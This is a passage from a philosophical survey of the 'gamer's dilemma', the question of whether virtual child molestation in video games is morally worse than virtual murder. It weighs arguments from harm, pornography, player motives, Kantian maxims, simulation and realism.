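Several critics rejected the second step. Patridge argues that a scene can be pornographic without being pornography, and borrows Jerrold Levinson's comparison with a painting, which can be photographic without being a photograph. Bartel had relied on a definition by the philosopher Michael Rea, which depends on how people use the material. Roughly, a person treats something as pornography if they want its content to arouse or gratify them sexually and would have little interest in it otherwise. Something is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will treat it this way. Generations of American boys used the Sears catalogue for this purpose, but it was not pornography, because Sears printed it for shoppers.

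On this definition, the content of a game is not enough to make it pornography. Patridge imagines guests at a party playing a game about assaulting children. None of them is aroused, and they laugh because the game is so outrageous. If its makers intended it for players like these, it is not pornography, yet someone who objects to virtual molestation would surely object to it. She adds that Bartel does not need the term "pornography", because Levy's reason applies to any imagery that sexualises inequality.

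Young has a different objection to the second step. Child pornography in the usual sense records a child's abuse, and the Supreme Court held in 1982 that each later viewing injures the child again. Young concludes that child pornography is a form of child abuse. A wholly computer-generated image abuses nobody, so Young classifies it as pornography but not as child pornography. An image with a real child pasted into it would be different, because it exploits that child.

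The disagreement is partly about the term "child pornography". As Young acknowledges, the law typically classifies virtual images as child pornography. But however we define the term, pornography made with real children is wrong chiefly because of its victims, and virtual molestation has none. Using the same term for both makes them sound equally bad without giving a reason to think so. Levy's reason applies to both, but it is a small part of what is wrong with a photograph of real abuse.

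A weaker objection might still be enough for Bartel, who only has to show that virtual molestation is wrong, not that it is as wrong as real child pornography. But it would not explain the strength of people's reaction. Danaher similarly worries about deriving the wrongness of child pornography from the wrongness of mainstream pornography. This makes a judgement that should be uncontested less secure, because people disagree about whether mainstream pornography is wrong.

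### Games that Bartel's argument misses

Luck and his colleague Nathan Ellerby replied to Bartel in 2013. They argued that even if he was right about child pornography, he had dealt with only some versions of the dilemma.

Luck and Ellerby described a game in which the player can start an act of molestation through dialogue. The screen then fades to black, and when play resumes it is clear what has happened. The game has depicted no sexual act, so Bartel's first step is false of it. They expected many players to object anyway, and inferred that the objection must have a "deeper reason". Bartel had mentioned off-screen acts but thought they were not part of the dilemma. They seem to belong to it, since the dilemma is about what the player does, and the player has chosen the same act whether or not the screen shows it.

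Bartel also assumed that people who choose virtual molestation must like something about it for its own sake. Luck's game about the Crown Jewels is again a counterexample, because its player may only want to win.

Their most general complaint was that the fourth step leaves the same gap Young finds in the harm answer, since virtual murder could still be wrong for some other reason. Danaher gives the example of shoplifting, which is wrong because it takes someone else's property. Murder takes no one's property, but nobody would conclude that it is permissible. Bartel had allowed that some virtual murders might be wrong for other reasons, but he thought those cases fell outside Luck's dilemma. This would not persuade Tillson, who thinks even ordinary virtual murder is wrong.

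### Whether harm to women is the wrong reason

Patridge accepts Levy's claim that virtual child pornography harms women, and she allows that Bartel may have "technically" resolved the dilemma. But she thinks he gives the wrong kind of reason. Luck's problem troubles people because the player virtually assaults a child, and Bartel's explanation of why this is wrong makes no essential reference to children.

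Young agrees that the objection should be about the depicted abuse of children. Young also admits that nobody has said what distinguishes the right sort of reason from the wrong sort. Young suspects that Patridge relies on a shared sense that something is not quite right.

How much this matters depends on why one wants an answer. In *Framing the Gamer's Dilemma*, Hemmingsen (2024) points out that philosophers use the dilemma for different purposes. Some use it as a puzzle for testing moral theories. They want a principle that makes virtual murder permissible and virtual molestation impermissible, and it need not be one that anybody had in mind. Bartel's answer could solve this puzzle. Other people want to know whether their own moral views are consistent and how they should act. Hemmingsen thinks an answer for them has to draw on what they actually think, even if they could not have put it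 into words beforehand. An answer based on harm to women would satisfy them only if concern for women turned out to be part of why they objected.

We can test this by imagining a society in which men and women are equal. Levy's objection would not apply there, because it depends on sexism. If people there would still condemn virtual molestation, as seems likely, they must have another reason. Levy may then be right about the harm, but he has not identified people's reason for condemning it. Their agreement with him would be a coincidence and would not support his theory.

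### Choosing victims because they are children

Patridge tentatively offers a reason that concerns children. In the party game, the player hunts characters because they are children, and real abusers often choose their victims for the same reason. She thinks it is reasonable to see such a game as a reflection of real injustice, and anyone who sees it that way will find it hard to enjoy. Players of an ordinary shooting game do not choose targets for this kind of reason, but players of a game about lynching black characters would. She thinks it an advantage of her account that this form of virtual murder is also open to criticism.

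This resembles the answer about singling out children, which Luck had rejected by comparing how harmful the real crimes are. Patridge avoids his reply by denying that a virtual act takes its moral status directly from the real one. She considers instead whether the details of the game reasonably bring a real injustice to mind. She admits that her argument is unfinished, because to criticise people who do enjoy the game, she would have to show that they *ought* to see it as reflecting reality, not just that they reasonably could. She thinks this is easier to show for racist jokes, and suspects that the argument about children would have to appeal to how helpless the real victims are.

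The Crown Jewels game is a problem for Patridge too. In Young's description, the victim is a guard's daughter, so the player chooses her because of her father's job, not her age. Patridge could reply that the scene still brings real abuse to mind. But then the player's reason for choosing the victim no longer matters, and a realistic virtual murder brings real murders to mind just as easily.

### Extending the argument to all sexual violence

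Montefiore and Formosa try to repair Levy's argument so that it no longer concerns only women. Patridge had claimed that people, at least in the United States, have very little tolerance for images that sexualise children. Montefiore and Formosa doubt this, pointing to the sexualisation of teenage celebrities and the popularity of pornography that makes women look childlike. If society does sexualise children, then a game that makes their abuse erotic could reinforce this and harm children directly.

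However, they concede in a note that their evidence suggests tolerance of attraction to adolescents who have gone through puberty, not to younger children. This evidence therefore gives little support to the argument in the cases people find most disturbing.

Montefiore and Formosa's other suggestion, that people may not be reacting specifically to the victim's age, is more promising. *BioShock* and *Crusader Kings II* involve the murder of children, while few games involve the sexual assault of adults, and those that do, such as *RapeLay*, are highly controversial. Montefiore and Formosa infer that the intuition may be about virtual sexual violence in general. If so, a reason that mentions women becomes relevant, because the judgement about children is part of a wider judgement that also covers women.

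They then need a difference between sexual violence and murder, which they draw from Australian figures. In 2020 there were 396 homicide victims, of whom 67 percent were male. There were 27,505 sexual assault victims, about 69 for every homicide victim. Of these, 84 percent were female and 46 percent were under 15. The true numbers for sexual assault are much higher. A 2016 survey suggested that 200,000 adults had been sexually assaulted in the previous 12 months, and by one estimate about 1.4 million adults had experienced sexual abuse before they were 15.

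Attitudes differ as well. According to the same paper, 42 percent of Australians agreed that women commonly use accusations of sexual assault to get back at men. Montefiore and Formosa know of no comparable attitudes to murder. They conclude that virtual sexual assault has far more potential than virtual murder to reinforce and normalise existing attitudes, but admit that they have no evidence that it has this effect.

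The figures measure how common the crime and the attitudes are, but not what a game would add to them. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation either. Speeding is far more common than murder, and many people excuse it, but nobody thinks speeding in *Grand Theft Auto* is worse than killing pedestrians. The argument has to be that sexual assault is both common and very serious, and that people's willingness to doubt its victims helps it continue.

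This is plausible for adult victims but less so for children, because the survey question was about women who accuse men. Someone who distrusts these women may still be horrified by child abuse.

Researchers could test part of the argument by measuring whether games that contain sexual violence against adults change players' beliefs about real assault. The results might be as unexpected as the Singapore students' beliefs about car theft. Until this is tested, the repaired argument, like the harm answer, rests on a plausible guess about what games do to people.

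### Which games the repaired argument covers

If the guess is correct, the argument works best for a game designed to arouse players by depicting abuse. Montefiore and Formosa accept that the dilemma could be resolved for a game that is unambiguously child pornography and deliberately encourages *surrogate* fantasies, which people enjoy because they satisfy a desire to do the real thing. Unlike an ordinary murder game, such a game makes inequality erotic. *RapeLay* would be wrong for the same reason.

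Some virtual murders would be wrong too. Danaher mentions a game that lets the player murder only women, which might reinforce inequality. The case against it would be stronger if the game presented their deaths as sexually exciting. This seems right, since most people would probably object to that game more than to one with random victims.

Patridge notes that pornography can be written, so an explicit game made entirely of text could also make inequality erotic. But a text game might state in one flat sentence that the player's character has molested a child, then move on to the next puzzle. In another game, the characters might be coloured squares, and only the instructions would explain what it means when one square touches another. Neither game makes anything erotic, except perhaps for a player who supplies the fantasy. The scene that fades to black need not be erotic either.

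The repaired argument gives no reason to object to these games. Few players would mind if the flat sentence reported a murder instead. Many would probably still dislike the original sentence, though less than an explicit scene. If they think choosing it is wrong, they are not objecting to erotic content. Their judgement belongs to what Montefiore and Formosa call the narrow dilemma, which is limited to cases where a game presents murder and molestation in the same way and only molestation seems wrong.

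## The player's motives and fantasies, from 2013

People who dislike even the flat sentence in the text game may be thinking about the player who chose it. It is easy to think of innocent reasons for running over a pedestrian in *Grand Theft Auto*, but much harder to think of one for molesting a virtual child. From 2013, several philosophers argued that when a virtual act is wrong, it is wrong because of what the player wants or approves of.

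Their accounts are easiest to compare if we keep the act the same and change the player. Suppose Cora and Greg both play the text game, and both choose the option to have their character molest a child. Cora is curious whether the game will really allow it and what will happen next, while Greg likes the thought of doing it. They press the same key and read the same sentence. Later, each has the character murder a stranger, Cora again out of curiosity and Greg because he likes the thought of killing someone.

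### Strategy, enjoyment and substitution

Young's 2013 paper compared the molestation of children in games with the murder of children, so that the victims were the same age. Hemmingsen reports that Young distinguished three motives. A player may perform the act as part of a strategy for winning, for fun, or as a substitute for doing it in real life. Luck's jewel thief has the strategic motive. Greg is looking for a substitute if he wants to perform the act in real life. Cora probably does it for fun, although her enjoyment comes from finding out how the game works.

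Hemmingsen thinks that on this scheme both acts are probably acceptable when the motive is strategic and probably unacceptable when the player wants a substitute for the real act. Enjoyment is harder to judge. Young himself found that none of the three motives gave a "basis for the selective prohibition of one virtual act over the other". If Greg's virtual molestation is wrong because he wants the real thing, his virtual murder of the stranger is wrong for the same reason.

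Because the verdict on enjoyment is less clear, Hemmingsen suggests that someone might still find a difference there between virtual murder and virtual molestation. People may be able to enjoy the two acts in different ways. A player who runs over a pedestrian may be laughing at how the body bounces. It is less clear that anyone could enjoy virtual molestation so innocently, but the guests at Patridge's imaginary party, who laugh because their game is outrageous, seem to come close.

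In a 2020 book, Young made a different distinction, between idle and surrogate fantasies. Surrogate fantasies, which Montefiore and Formosa later took up, satisfy a desire to do the real thing. Someone with an idle fantasy enjoys imagining something without wanting to do it. An office worker, for example, might enjoy picturing pushing the boss off the roof but be horrified by a real chance to do it. So we can't tell which kind of fantasy Greg has just from knowing that he likes the thought of the act.

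It seems plausible that most people who seek out virtual molestation have a surrogate fantasy, while most who seek out virtual murder have an idle one. If so, the usual judgements would be right about typical players. But people making those judgements would be comparing murder as an idle fantasy with molestation as a surrogate one, and on Young's view the two are equally bad when both are surrogate fantasies.

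This still doesn't explain what is wrong with a surrogate fantasy that harms nobody. One could even say that Greg has found the safest way to satisfy a dangerous desire.

### Trying on a desire

The philosopher Brandon Cooke argued that it cannot be wrong to imagine something immoral as part of engaging with fiction, because imagining something does not mean endorsing it. Bartel and Cremaldi (2017), in *'It's Just a Story'*, replied that Cooke overlooks how people use some fictions. Their example is pornography about rape fantasies. They argue that proper engagement with pornography involves the consumer's own desires, and that people often use it to "try on" a desire. If it is wrong to desire something immoral, they reason, it is also wrong to cultivate that desire, and some people cultivate it by imagining. Bartel and Cremaldi criticize only those people.

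The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Cecchinato (2023), in *Double-Standard Moralism*, describes Cooke as allowing that engaging with a fiction is wrong if it leads someone to embrace a blameworthy belief or attitude in real life. The remaining question would be whether feeding a desire counts as leading someone to embrace such an attitude.

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that the desire itself is wrong. People do not choose their sexual desires, and someone who has an unwanted one and never acts on it does not obviously deserve blame. Cultivating a desire is different because it is something a person does. Bartel and Cremaldi could drop the premise and say only that everyone has reason not to strengthen a desire to hurt people. They would then need evidence that imagining strengthens the desire rather than providing an outlet for it, a question Luck had raised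 earlier.

If it strengthens the desire, the argument counts against Greg. Whether it also counts against Cora depends on what she is curious about. If she only wonders what the program will do, she isn't trying on a desire. But if she wonders what it would be like to want to molest a child, the argument counts against her too, because she is trying on the sort of desire that Bartel and Cremaldi have in mind, even though she has never had it before.

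A player could also imaginatively adopt the desire to kill. Most violent games don't depend on this, because they usually engage the desire to win, whereas pornography engages a desire for what it shows. This distinguishes typical murder games from pornographic ones, but the distinction does not apply to the text game.

Bartel had by then moved away from his 2012 argument, which condemned virtual molestation because of what the game depicts. Hemmingsen reports that in 2015 Bartel proposed asking whether the player freely chooses the act in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which requires the player to identify with it. By this test, Greg would be less open to criticism if he gave in to a desire he hated than if he were content with it. According to a summary on the podcast Ethics and Video Games (2022), Bartel's position in his 2020 book *Video Games, Violence, and the Ethics of Fantasy*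 is that what matters is the player's reasons and character, whatever the act, which would make the dilemma's focus on the act misplaced.

### Enjoying and endorsing

Sebastian Ostritsch agreed with the amoralist in 2017 that playing a game is never wrong in itself. He distinguished two senses of "enjoy" in reply to critics, who often assume that anyone who plays a game about a terrible act must enjoy the act. In the weak sense, people enjoy a game if it holds their attention. In *That Dragon, Cancer*, the player follows a family whose small child has cancer. People who play it to the end presumably enjoy it in the weak sense, but it would be odd to say that they had fun. Having fun is the strong sense, and only that seems objectionable when the subject is rape or murder. An actor can likewise be absorbed in playing a murderer without approving of murder. So we cannot tell Cora's attitude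 just from the fact that she played.

Ostritsch thought a game itself could be immoral if it endorsed an immoral outlook. In his sense, a film or game endorses an outlook when it promotes that outlook for the real world and doesn't merely depict it. The Nazi propaganda film *Jew Süss* (1940) promoted real hatred of Jews, and *KZ Manager*, a game about running a death camp, glorifies real mass murder. One has to consider a game as a whole to see what it endorses. *Grand Theft Auto V* makes the player torture a man, but Ostritsch read the game as a satire that ridicules the world it shows. He thought people may play even an immoral game, for instance for research, as long as they recognise its outlook and disapprove of it.

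Hemmingsen describes this view from the player's side. A player who has fun performing the act endorses it, and endorsing virtual murder is as bad as endorsing virtual molestation. Cora has therefore done nothing wrong, as long as she disapproves of whatever the game promotes, while Greg has done wrong both times.

But many people who run over pedestrians in *Grand Theft Auto* also have fun, and so seem to be in Greg's position. Ostritsch could say that they are enjoying the satire, though many of them have probably never noticed it. Young objected that the strong sense of enjoyment was too crude to matter this much morally, and he seems to be right. Having fun while killing a pedestrian is different from having fun because one is killing a pedestrian. Given this difference, we still have to ask what the player enjoys about the act, and players could enjoy either virtual murder or virtual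 molestation for bad reasons.

### Whether sexual violence can be played without fantasy

Cecchinato's account is more ambitious, because it is meant to separate the acts themselves. It starts from the fact that people judge fiction more leniently than life. Audiences laugh at nuclear war in *Dr. Strangelove* and sympathise with the gangster Tony Soprano, whom they would despise if he were real. Cecchinato thinks fiction has its own, more permissive moral standards, whereas an amoralist would conclude that no moral standards apply to it. He calls his view double-standard moralism. His main justification is that the moral importance of an event depends partly on its outcome, and a fictional killing leaves nobody dead.

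Fictional molestation abuses nobody, so this justification would seem to excuse it too. Cecchinato does not accept that result. He also does not think that a game's design settles how we should respond to it. The developer of *Rape Day* intended players to enjoy its rapes, but the right response is to condemn the rapes.

As Hemmingsen explains, Cecchinato distinguishes virtual murder from virtual molestation by arguing that it is wrong to fantasise about immoral things. He says a person fantasises about something when they imagine it actively and at length, imagine it as part of their own life, and desire or approve of it. Killing in a game usually involves what he calls "a more impersonal kind of imagining", in which a player might shoot a guard without picturing a life as a killer. Cecchinato finds it hard to think of a reason for virtual sexual assault that doesn't involve fantasising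 about it. Hemmingsen reads this argument as implying that virtual molestation is always wrong, while virtual murder often isn't.

Cora had such a reason. She briefly imagined the act as something the character did, and she neither desired nor approved of it. She met none of the three conditions. Luck's jewel thief need not meet them either, nor must someone whose job is to check games before a shop sells them. The account can show at most that virtual molestation usually involves fantasy.

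A defender might reply that Cora wasn't playing the game as its makers intended. Montefiore and Formosa suggest that when virtual molestation is pornographic, engaging with it as the developer intended, and so appropriately, means finding it erotic. Nothing like this is true of most virtual murder. Their suggestion seems right about a game like *RapeLay*. But the makers of the text game wrote one flat sentence and moved on to a puzzle, so Cora's response may be just what they intended.

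It is also unclear how much Cecchinato's principle condemns. The office worker imagines pushing the boss off the roof, and does so at length, with relish, and as part of their own life. If relish counts as approval, the principle makes a very common daydream wrong. If the person must really want to do what they imagine, the principle is about surrogate fantasies and reduces to Young's distinction, which treats murder and molestation alike.

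### Treating the act as real

Samuel Ulbricht gave a Kantian account in 2023. For Kant, an act is right or wrong because of its *maxim*, the principle that expresses what a person takes themselves to be doing and why. An act is wrong if the person could not consistently will that everyone acted on its maxim. A real murderer's maxim fails this test. A player's maxim is normally to *pretend* to murder someone or to pretend to molest a child, and there is no contradiction in a world where everyone does either.

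Ulbricht then describes an unusual player who knows that it is only a game but mentally deletes the word "pretend". This player uses the game to try to carry out the real crime in imagination. The player is now acting on the criminal's maxim, so the act is wrong, whether the crime is murder or molestation. Ulbricht concludes that there is no general moral difference between virtual murder and virtual molestation, because each is permissible when the player's maxim is to pretend and wrong when it is the criminal's.

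Ulbricht argues that this does not make a virtual murder as bad as a real one. On this account, both are forbidden, but a real attempt at murder violates a duty to another person, while the player violates only a duty to themselves.

It is hard to see how anyone could have the forbidden maxim, since the player must try to do something they know is impossible. Ulbricht says that people often act irrationally on purpose, and gives the example of a dieter who takes a third piece of cake. But the dieter can eat the cake, so this is not a close comparison to attempting something one knows is impossible.

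Even if such players exist, Greg need not be one of them. He can like the thought of molesting a child while knowing that he is only imagining it. His maxim would then be to pretend, which Ulbricht's test would permit. So the test clears Cora, as most accounts do, but it may also clear Greg, the player people find most disturbing.

Ulbricht offers an explanation of why molestation seems worse. Killing is so familiar in games that players stop thinking of it as killing and think instead of finishing the level, but hardly anyone could perform virtual molestation without having the act itself in mind. An act that is no longer part of the player's maxim cannot make the maxim wrong, so virtual molestation carries a greater risk of being wrong. But that risk could still be tiny, since Cora is only pretending even though she has molestation in mind when she presses the key.

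### What a likely motive can justify

These accounts mostly distinguish two kinds of player. Where they judge virtual molestation worse than virtual murder, it is because a player who chooses molestation is more likely to have a bad motive. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of every 100 players who choose virtual molestation are like Greg, but only one of every 100 who choose virtual murder is. If these figures were roughly right, learning that a stranger had chosen virtual molestation would be a good reason to suspect a bad motive.

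The suspicion should go away if we find out that the player was only curious, so we can test whether motive is what people object to. People who were judging Cora's motive should withdraw their criticism if she explains herself and they believe her. Some critics probably would. Others might say that she shouldn't have done it anyway, and they must have some other objection.

It is also hard to see how other players' motives could make Cora's act wrong. Some of the millions of people who bought *Modern Warfare 2* presumably liked the thought of killing, but hardly anyone thinks this makes it wrong for the rest to play.

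A likely motive can justify decisions other than blame. Parents who learn that a babysitter plays a molestation game can look for another babysitter without finding out the first one's motive, because a mistake could seriously harm their child. A shop that cannot tell Cora from Greg might refuse to sell the game to either of them, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who could safely go faster. But the shop would need a reason to stop Greg, such as evidence that playing makes him more dangerous. Even a fair rule against selling the game would not show that Cora did anything wrong before the rule existed.

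### Whether simulating a wrong is itself wrong

Someone who still blames Cora needs an objection that doesn't depend on her motive. Tillson's *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* gives one. He argues that it is *pro tanto* wrong to make a character do something that would be wrong in real life, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, though stronger reasons can outweigh that one. On his view, this is true whatever the player's motive and whatever the effects, even for the last person on earth.

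Tillson uses "simulating" to mean choosing a character's actions through a system that responds to the choice. The player need not feel immersed or identify with the character. Watching a film is different, because the viewer chooses nothing. A viewer can watch *Schindler's List* respectfully or disrespectfully, depending on their attitude. But Tillson thinks there would be something wrong with playing a game version in which the player took the Nazis' side and pursued their aims, whatever the player felt.

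Tillson begins his argument by imagining a brilliant programmer at your school, whom he calls the Devious Super Geek. The programmer builds detailed virtual models of you and your classmates and simulates doing serious wrongs to them. You never find out, and nothing happens to you. He thinks the programmer has still wronged you by disrespecting you, much as people do when they ridicule someone behind their back.

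Tillson then changes the case one step at a time. Two programmers swap programs, so that each mistreats models of the other's classmates. Another programmer models real strangers, and the next models imaginary members of real groups, such as immigrants or homeless people. Each case still seems wrong to Tillson, who argues that if mistreating an imaginary immigrant shows disrespect for immigrants, then mistreating an imaginary human being shows disrespect for humanity. The same goes for any kind of being that can think or suffer, and Tillson accepts that this includes the aliens and zombies in shooting games.

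Tillson even extends the argument to justified killing. Shooting German soldiers in the Second World War was justified because it helped to stop the Nazis, but a player who shoots virtual German soldiers isn't stopping anyone. He argues that the reason against killing carries over into the game without the justification.

The case of the classmates is persuasive, but that may be partly because the programmer used your likeness without asking. You would probably also be upset if he had simulated marrying you, even though marrying someone isn't wrong. That complaint doesn't apply when the victims are imaginary. If they are imaginary immigrants, Patridge's social meanings might provide a different complaint, since such a program could draw on a history of real contempt. Neither complaint applies to a pedestrian with a randomly generated face, and it is hard to say whom the player insults by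 running it over.

Tillson would answer that a person can show disrespect without meaning to, as when someone pushes into a queue. But pushing into a queue makes other people wait longer, while playing a single-player game takes nothing from anybody. His case of mocking someone with an intellectual disability who cannot know about it is a better comparison, though the person mocked is a real individual.

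Reflective equilibrium also allows someone to reject the argument. A person who is more certain that virtual murder is innocent than that every step holds can conclude that one of the steps must fail. Tillson is more certain about virtual molestation and virtual torture, so he gives up the view that virtual murder is innocent, and suggests that people accept virtual murder because they are used to simulated violence.

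Tillson also considers whether the programmer could make the simulation acceptable by getting permission. He thinks permission would remove only part of the wrong. He recalls a pupil at a school where he trained who agreed to let a more powerful pupil clean a canteen table with her hair, and the teachers rightly stopped it. In any case, a player cannot ask all of humanity for permission.

Some reasons can outweigh the disrespect. Soldiers and police officers may simulate killing to train. If playing prevented real crimes, that might also justify it, but Tillson cites a review that found no support for this. He is doubtful about games meant to teach the player something. In *Spec Ops: The Line*, the player has to fire white phosphorus at soldiers to continue, and at the end a character points out that none of it would have happened if the player had stopped. Tillson thinks the game's makers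 considered stopping the best response. He doesn't count the player's pleasure as a justification at all, and thinks it makes the playing worse, just as a bully's enjoyment makes bullying worse.

On this account both Cora and Greg did something wrong when they chose to molest the virtual child, and Greg's enjoyment made it worse. Cora's curiosity might weigh against the wrong, though Tillson doubts that much in ordinary play outweighs it. His account therefore provides an objection to the act itself, which the accounts of motive could not. But the objection applies equally to their virtual murder of the stranger. Tillson could say that some simulated wrongs are more disrespectful than others, and that molestation is among the worst. He would then need a way to rank them, and ranking them by how bad the real acts are would not obviously put molestation above murder.

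## Story, control and realism, from 2015

Tillson and most of the philosophers who wrote about motives assumed that people judge virtual murder and virtual molestation differently. From 2015, others questioned this. They suspected that people picture the two acts in different kinds of game, and would judge them the same way if the games were alike. These philosophers wanted to *dissolve* the dilemma by denying that one or both of the intuitions are correct, at least in some cases, rather than *resolve* it by finding a moral difference between the acts.

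### Stories and simulations

Ali made the first attempt in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*. He begins by asking what a player is doing when a character kills someone. In the *Uncharted* games, the treasure hunter Nathan Drake mostly kills people who are trying to kill him, so a player who follows the story engages in virtual self-defence. Ali then imagines a player who fantasises about murder, happens to look like Drake, mutes the sound and skips the story. Drake is still defending himself, but Ali thinks this player commits virtual murder.

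Ali rejects classifying a virtual act by the game's story alone or by the player's purposes alone. If only the story counted, the dilemma would be about what designers depict rather than what players do. If only the player's purposes counted, the answer would depend on how perverse the player was, whichever act they chose. Ali therefore considers players who engage with a game *appropriately*, roughly as its designers intended.

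Ali distinguishes three types of game by what their designers intend. Sporting games, such as *Pong*, are played to win, while storytelling games, such as *The Last of Us*, are designed to tell a story. Simulation games, such as *SimCity* and *The Sims*, have no set goal or story of their own, but let players enjoy the freedom to do things. Most games mix these elements, and *Grand Theft Auto* has all three.

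Ali thinks that virtual murder and virtual molestation can both be permissible in a storytelling game. His example is *God of War*, a violent series set in ancient Greece. Its vengeful hero, Kratos, already has sex off-screen, and Ali imagines a sequel in which he punishes an enemy by molesting the enemy's child, also off-screen. Kratos's act is plainly wrong, but Ali doubts that the player does anything wrong by playing through it, any more than someone does by reading a novel about such a man. He assumes that the game does not depict the act pornographically and that the story's moral outlook is not objectionable.

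One could object, drawing on Brey's contrast between readers and players, that the player makes Kratos act. Ali replies that a reader also has to keep turning the pages and could put the book down. He holds the same view even if the game lets the player choose between murdering the whole family on-screen and molesting the child off-screen. He compares this to a book with several endings and sees no reason why a reader would have to avoid one ending but not the other.

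Ali thinks both acts are wrong in a simulation game. He asks readers to imagine *Grand Theft Auto* without its story. He says players of the real series see a dark satire of a violent society, while outsiders see only the freedom to attack people. Without the story, the outsiders would be right, and Ali thinks it would be wrong to murder people in such a game just for enjoyment.

Ali uses this to explain the original intuitions. When people think of virtual murder, they think of existing games, which nearly always have a story or a contest. They know of no games about molestation, so they have to imagine one. Killing can be a means to something else, such as winning a war or getting revenge, but people find it hard to think of any reason for molestation except enjoying it. On Ali's account, they therefore imagine a game that exists for that enjoyment, which would be a simulation, and compare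 it with murder in a game that has a story or a contest.

The explanation is plausible, because people who condemn virtual molestation probably do imagine a game designed for people who want to do it. Ali's claim about simulation games is harder to accept. In early versions of *The Sims*, one of his own examples, many players amused themselves by deleting the ladder while a character was in the swimming pool, so that the character drowned. No story or contest excuses this, yet people usually treat it as funny. Hardly anyone would find it funny if players could molest the same characters.

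A reviewer of Ali's paper had raised a similar worry that people might judge virtual murder and virtual molestation differently even within simulation games. Ali answered that a player who enacts murder for its own sake wants to harm an innocent person, if only virtually, and acts on that desire. He said people might think molestation worse but would not think murder acceptable, though the example of the drowned Sims suggests that some people would.

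### Luck's competitive game

In *Has Ali dissolved the gamer's dilemma?* (2018), Luck argued that Ali had not dissolved it, "at least not fully". Montefiore and Formosa report that Luck was willing to grant Ali the extreme cases, in which the player has almost no control or almost complete control. But Luck thought there were still storytelling games and simulation games between these extremes in which murder seems fine and molestation does not.

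Luck also pointed to the sporting games, which Ali had set aside. He imagined a version of *Counter-Strike*, a competitive team shooter, to show that the two intuitions can still conflict when the player's aim is to win. Luck argued that this would not become a storytelling game in Ali's sense if a player invented a tragic history for their police officer and acted it out. The designers intended a contest, so a player who treats it as a story is not engaging with it appropriately.

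In *Virtual competitions and the gamer's dilemma*, Nader (2020) tried to extend Ali's answer to competitive play. According to Ali, Nader appeals to the competitors' consent. As with the rugby tackle, consent explains why shooting a friend's character in an online match doesn't wrong the friend.

But the dilemma concerns acts against computer-controlled characters, who cannot consent. The human opponents could agree to a match in which either team may molest a virtual child to score points, and their agreement would remove any complaint they had as opponents. People who object to the match would probably not be objecting on the opponents' behalf.

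### Three dilemmas in one

An answer based on competition also applies only to games, but people can perform virtual acts elsewhere. Someone could attack a computer-controlled character in VRChat, an online social world that is not a game, or in the software that developers use to test a scene. In *The video gamer's dilemmas*, Ali (2022) uses such cases to argue that Luck posed three problems.

The *gaming dilemma* is about which acts are permissible as moves in a game. It applies to board and card games about murder as much as to video games, but not to VRChat. The *representation dilemma* concerns what it is permissible to depict, so it also covers films and novels.

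The *simulation dilemma* is about acts that reproduce some, but not all, of the essential properties of the real thing. Ali calls these "simulations" and places them between real instances and representations. A virtual calculator that adds correctly is a real calculator, while one that only looks right represents a calculator. A murder in virtual reality might simulate murder by reproducing what a murderer sees and how a murderer moves, although nobody dies.

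Different replies work against different dilemmas. "It's just a game" does not help someone in VRChat. "Depicting something isn't endorsing it" may excuse a novelist, but it does not address a worry about re-enacting a crime. Ali also concluded that his earlier paper had contained two answers, one about stories that addressed the gaming dilemma and one about simulation games that addressed the simulation dilemma.

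The division explains why some of the earlier arguments seemed not to address each other. Patridge was writing about what images mean and Tillson about choosing to do something, so Patridge could be right about images even if Tillson was wrong about choices. The division helps players less, because running over a pedestrian in *Grand Theft Auto* is a move in a game, a depiction of a killing and a partial re-enactment of one. A player who wants to know whether it is permissible needs an answer to all three dilemmas. People also seem to react more strongly to molestation than to murder in all three. Ali himself allows that one could think worse of a developer who tested a scene by performing virtual molestation than of one who performed virtual murder.

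### Whether being virtual weakens every wrong equally

In 2021, the philosopher Davnall found a hidden assumption in Luck's version of the dilemma. Luck assumes that being virtual, which may make an act much less serious, does so to the same degree for every act, including murder and molestation.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that murder has a wrongness of 100 and child molestation a wrongness of 80, and that making an act virtual removes 95 percent of its wrongness. Virtual murder then scores 5 and virtual molestation 4. Wherever we draw the line between permissible and impermissible acts, we cannot permit virtual murder and prohibit virtual molestation unless making molestation virtual removes a smaller share of its wrongness.

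Davnall doubts that the discount is constant, because no constant discount applies to other fiction. Whether it is bad to read about a crime depends on much more than how bad the crime is. So anyone who applies a constant discount to games has to explain why games differ from other fiction.

One explanation would be that a game creates a virtual world in which the player's character really commits murder. Davnall calls this view *inflationary* and thinks games contain too little information to support it. Suppose a virtual nurse gives a patient an injection and the patient dies. The nurse may be an assassin or may have been unlucky. Even if a later scene revealed poison in the syringe, someone else might have put it there. It is also unclear whether a player has committed a virtual murder if they kill a villain, then reload an earlier save and finish the game without killing him.

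The opposite, *deflationary* view is that a game only produces images and the player looks at them. This removes the mystery, but also most of the difference between playing a game and watching a film. Davnall suggests comparing the player to an actor. An actor doesn't usually decide what happens in a scene, but makes many small decisions about how it happens. Similarly, a player who has to kill a monster can choose a shotgun, or a chainsaw for the extra gore. An actor can also perform something objectionable without an audience. If a man spent his evenings alone rehearsing scenes from the racist film *The Birth of a Nation*, we would think worse of him, but we wouldn't think worse of an actor for rehearsing *Macbeth*.

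The comparison shows why a single discount is too simple, since *Macbeth* is full of murder, but not that the discount is smaller for molestation. Actors have earned praise for playing child molesters in serious films, so on this view too the verdict seems to depend on the performance. Luck could also give up the constant discount and keep his dilemma. His third claim is only that there is no morally relevant difference between the two acts, and someone who says that being virtual excuses murder more than molestation still has to explain why.

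### How real the act feels

If the discount varies, it might vary with how real the act feels to the player. Ramirez (2020), in *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma*, argues that people object to a virtual act when it gives them a *virtually real experience*, one they treat as real while having it, even if they don't believe it is real. Someone standing on a virtual plank high above a city may know they are at home, but their heart races and their palms sweat.

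A virtually real experience requires more than what psychologists call *presence*, the feeling of being in the virtual place. People playing shooting games crane their necks to look round virtual corners, so they seem to feel present, but the killing rarely traumatises them. Ramirez thinks two features of a game's design determine whether an experience is virtually real.

*Perspectival fidelity* is the degree to which the game's point of view matches the player's own way of perceiving things. Seeing through the character's eyes increases it, as do wearing a headset that fills the field of view and swinging an arm to hit a ball instead of pressing a button. Background music and a display of the character's remaining health reduce it, because people don't have them in real life.

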